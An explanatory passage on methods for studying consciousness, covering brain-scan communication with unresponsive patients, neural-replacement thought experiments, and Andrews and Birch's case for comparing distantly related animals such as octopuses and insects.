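Adrian Owen's research group found a way to question some patients who could not respond outwardly. As Birch explained on 80,000 Hours, the researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis to answer "yes" and finding their way around their house to answer "no". These thoughts produce different patterns on brain scans, and some patients whom doctors had presumed unconscious answered clearly. The researchers could interpret the scans because healthy people, who can confirm what they are imagining, produce the same two patterns. Insects cannot confirm what they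 experience, so no insect can provide a similar reference for interpreting the brain activity of other insects.

People's reports of their experience could also help show which biological details matter. If a device replaced a small part of someone's visual system, that person could say whether they still saw colors. A loss of color would suggest that the device had left out something important, although researchers would have to check whether it had just passed on the wrong signals. This test would work only with imperfect replacements. In Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement, each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the person would say the same things whatever happened to their experience.

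Starting with people has drawbacks. Bias and poor memory can distort their reports, and their brains are far too large to map and simulate as researchers have done with the fly's. People are also only one example of consciousness. In the YFile essay, Andrews and Birch compare this to the search for life on other planets. Biologists know of only one origin of life, so they can't tell whether DNA is essential to life or is just what life on Earth happens to use. Studying monkeys and rats doesn't provide a second, independent example of consciousness, because they probably inherited it from an ancestor they share with people.

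Andrews and Birch therefore want researchers to study much more distantly related animals. Sentience may have evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in the group that includes insects and crabs. Features that all three share would be good candidates for what sentience requires, just as the repeated evolution of lenses shows how important they are for vision. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch suggests studying animal minds while questions about machines remain open.

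The comparison helps only if there are already good reasons to think that insects and octopuses feel. Andrews and Birch think a long and varied list of markers can provide them, but someone who starts out thinking insects are unlikely to feel will learn less from the traits insects share with people. That person could still look in other mammals for features that accompany reported experience in humans. Researchers could then search for the same features in a fly's connectome and use a running model to test whether the fly's circuits work in the same way.
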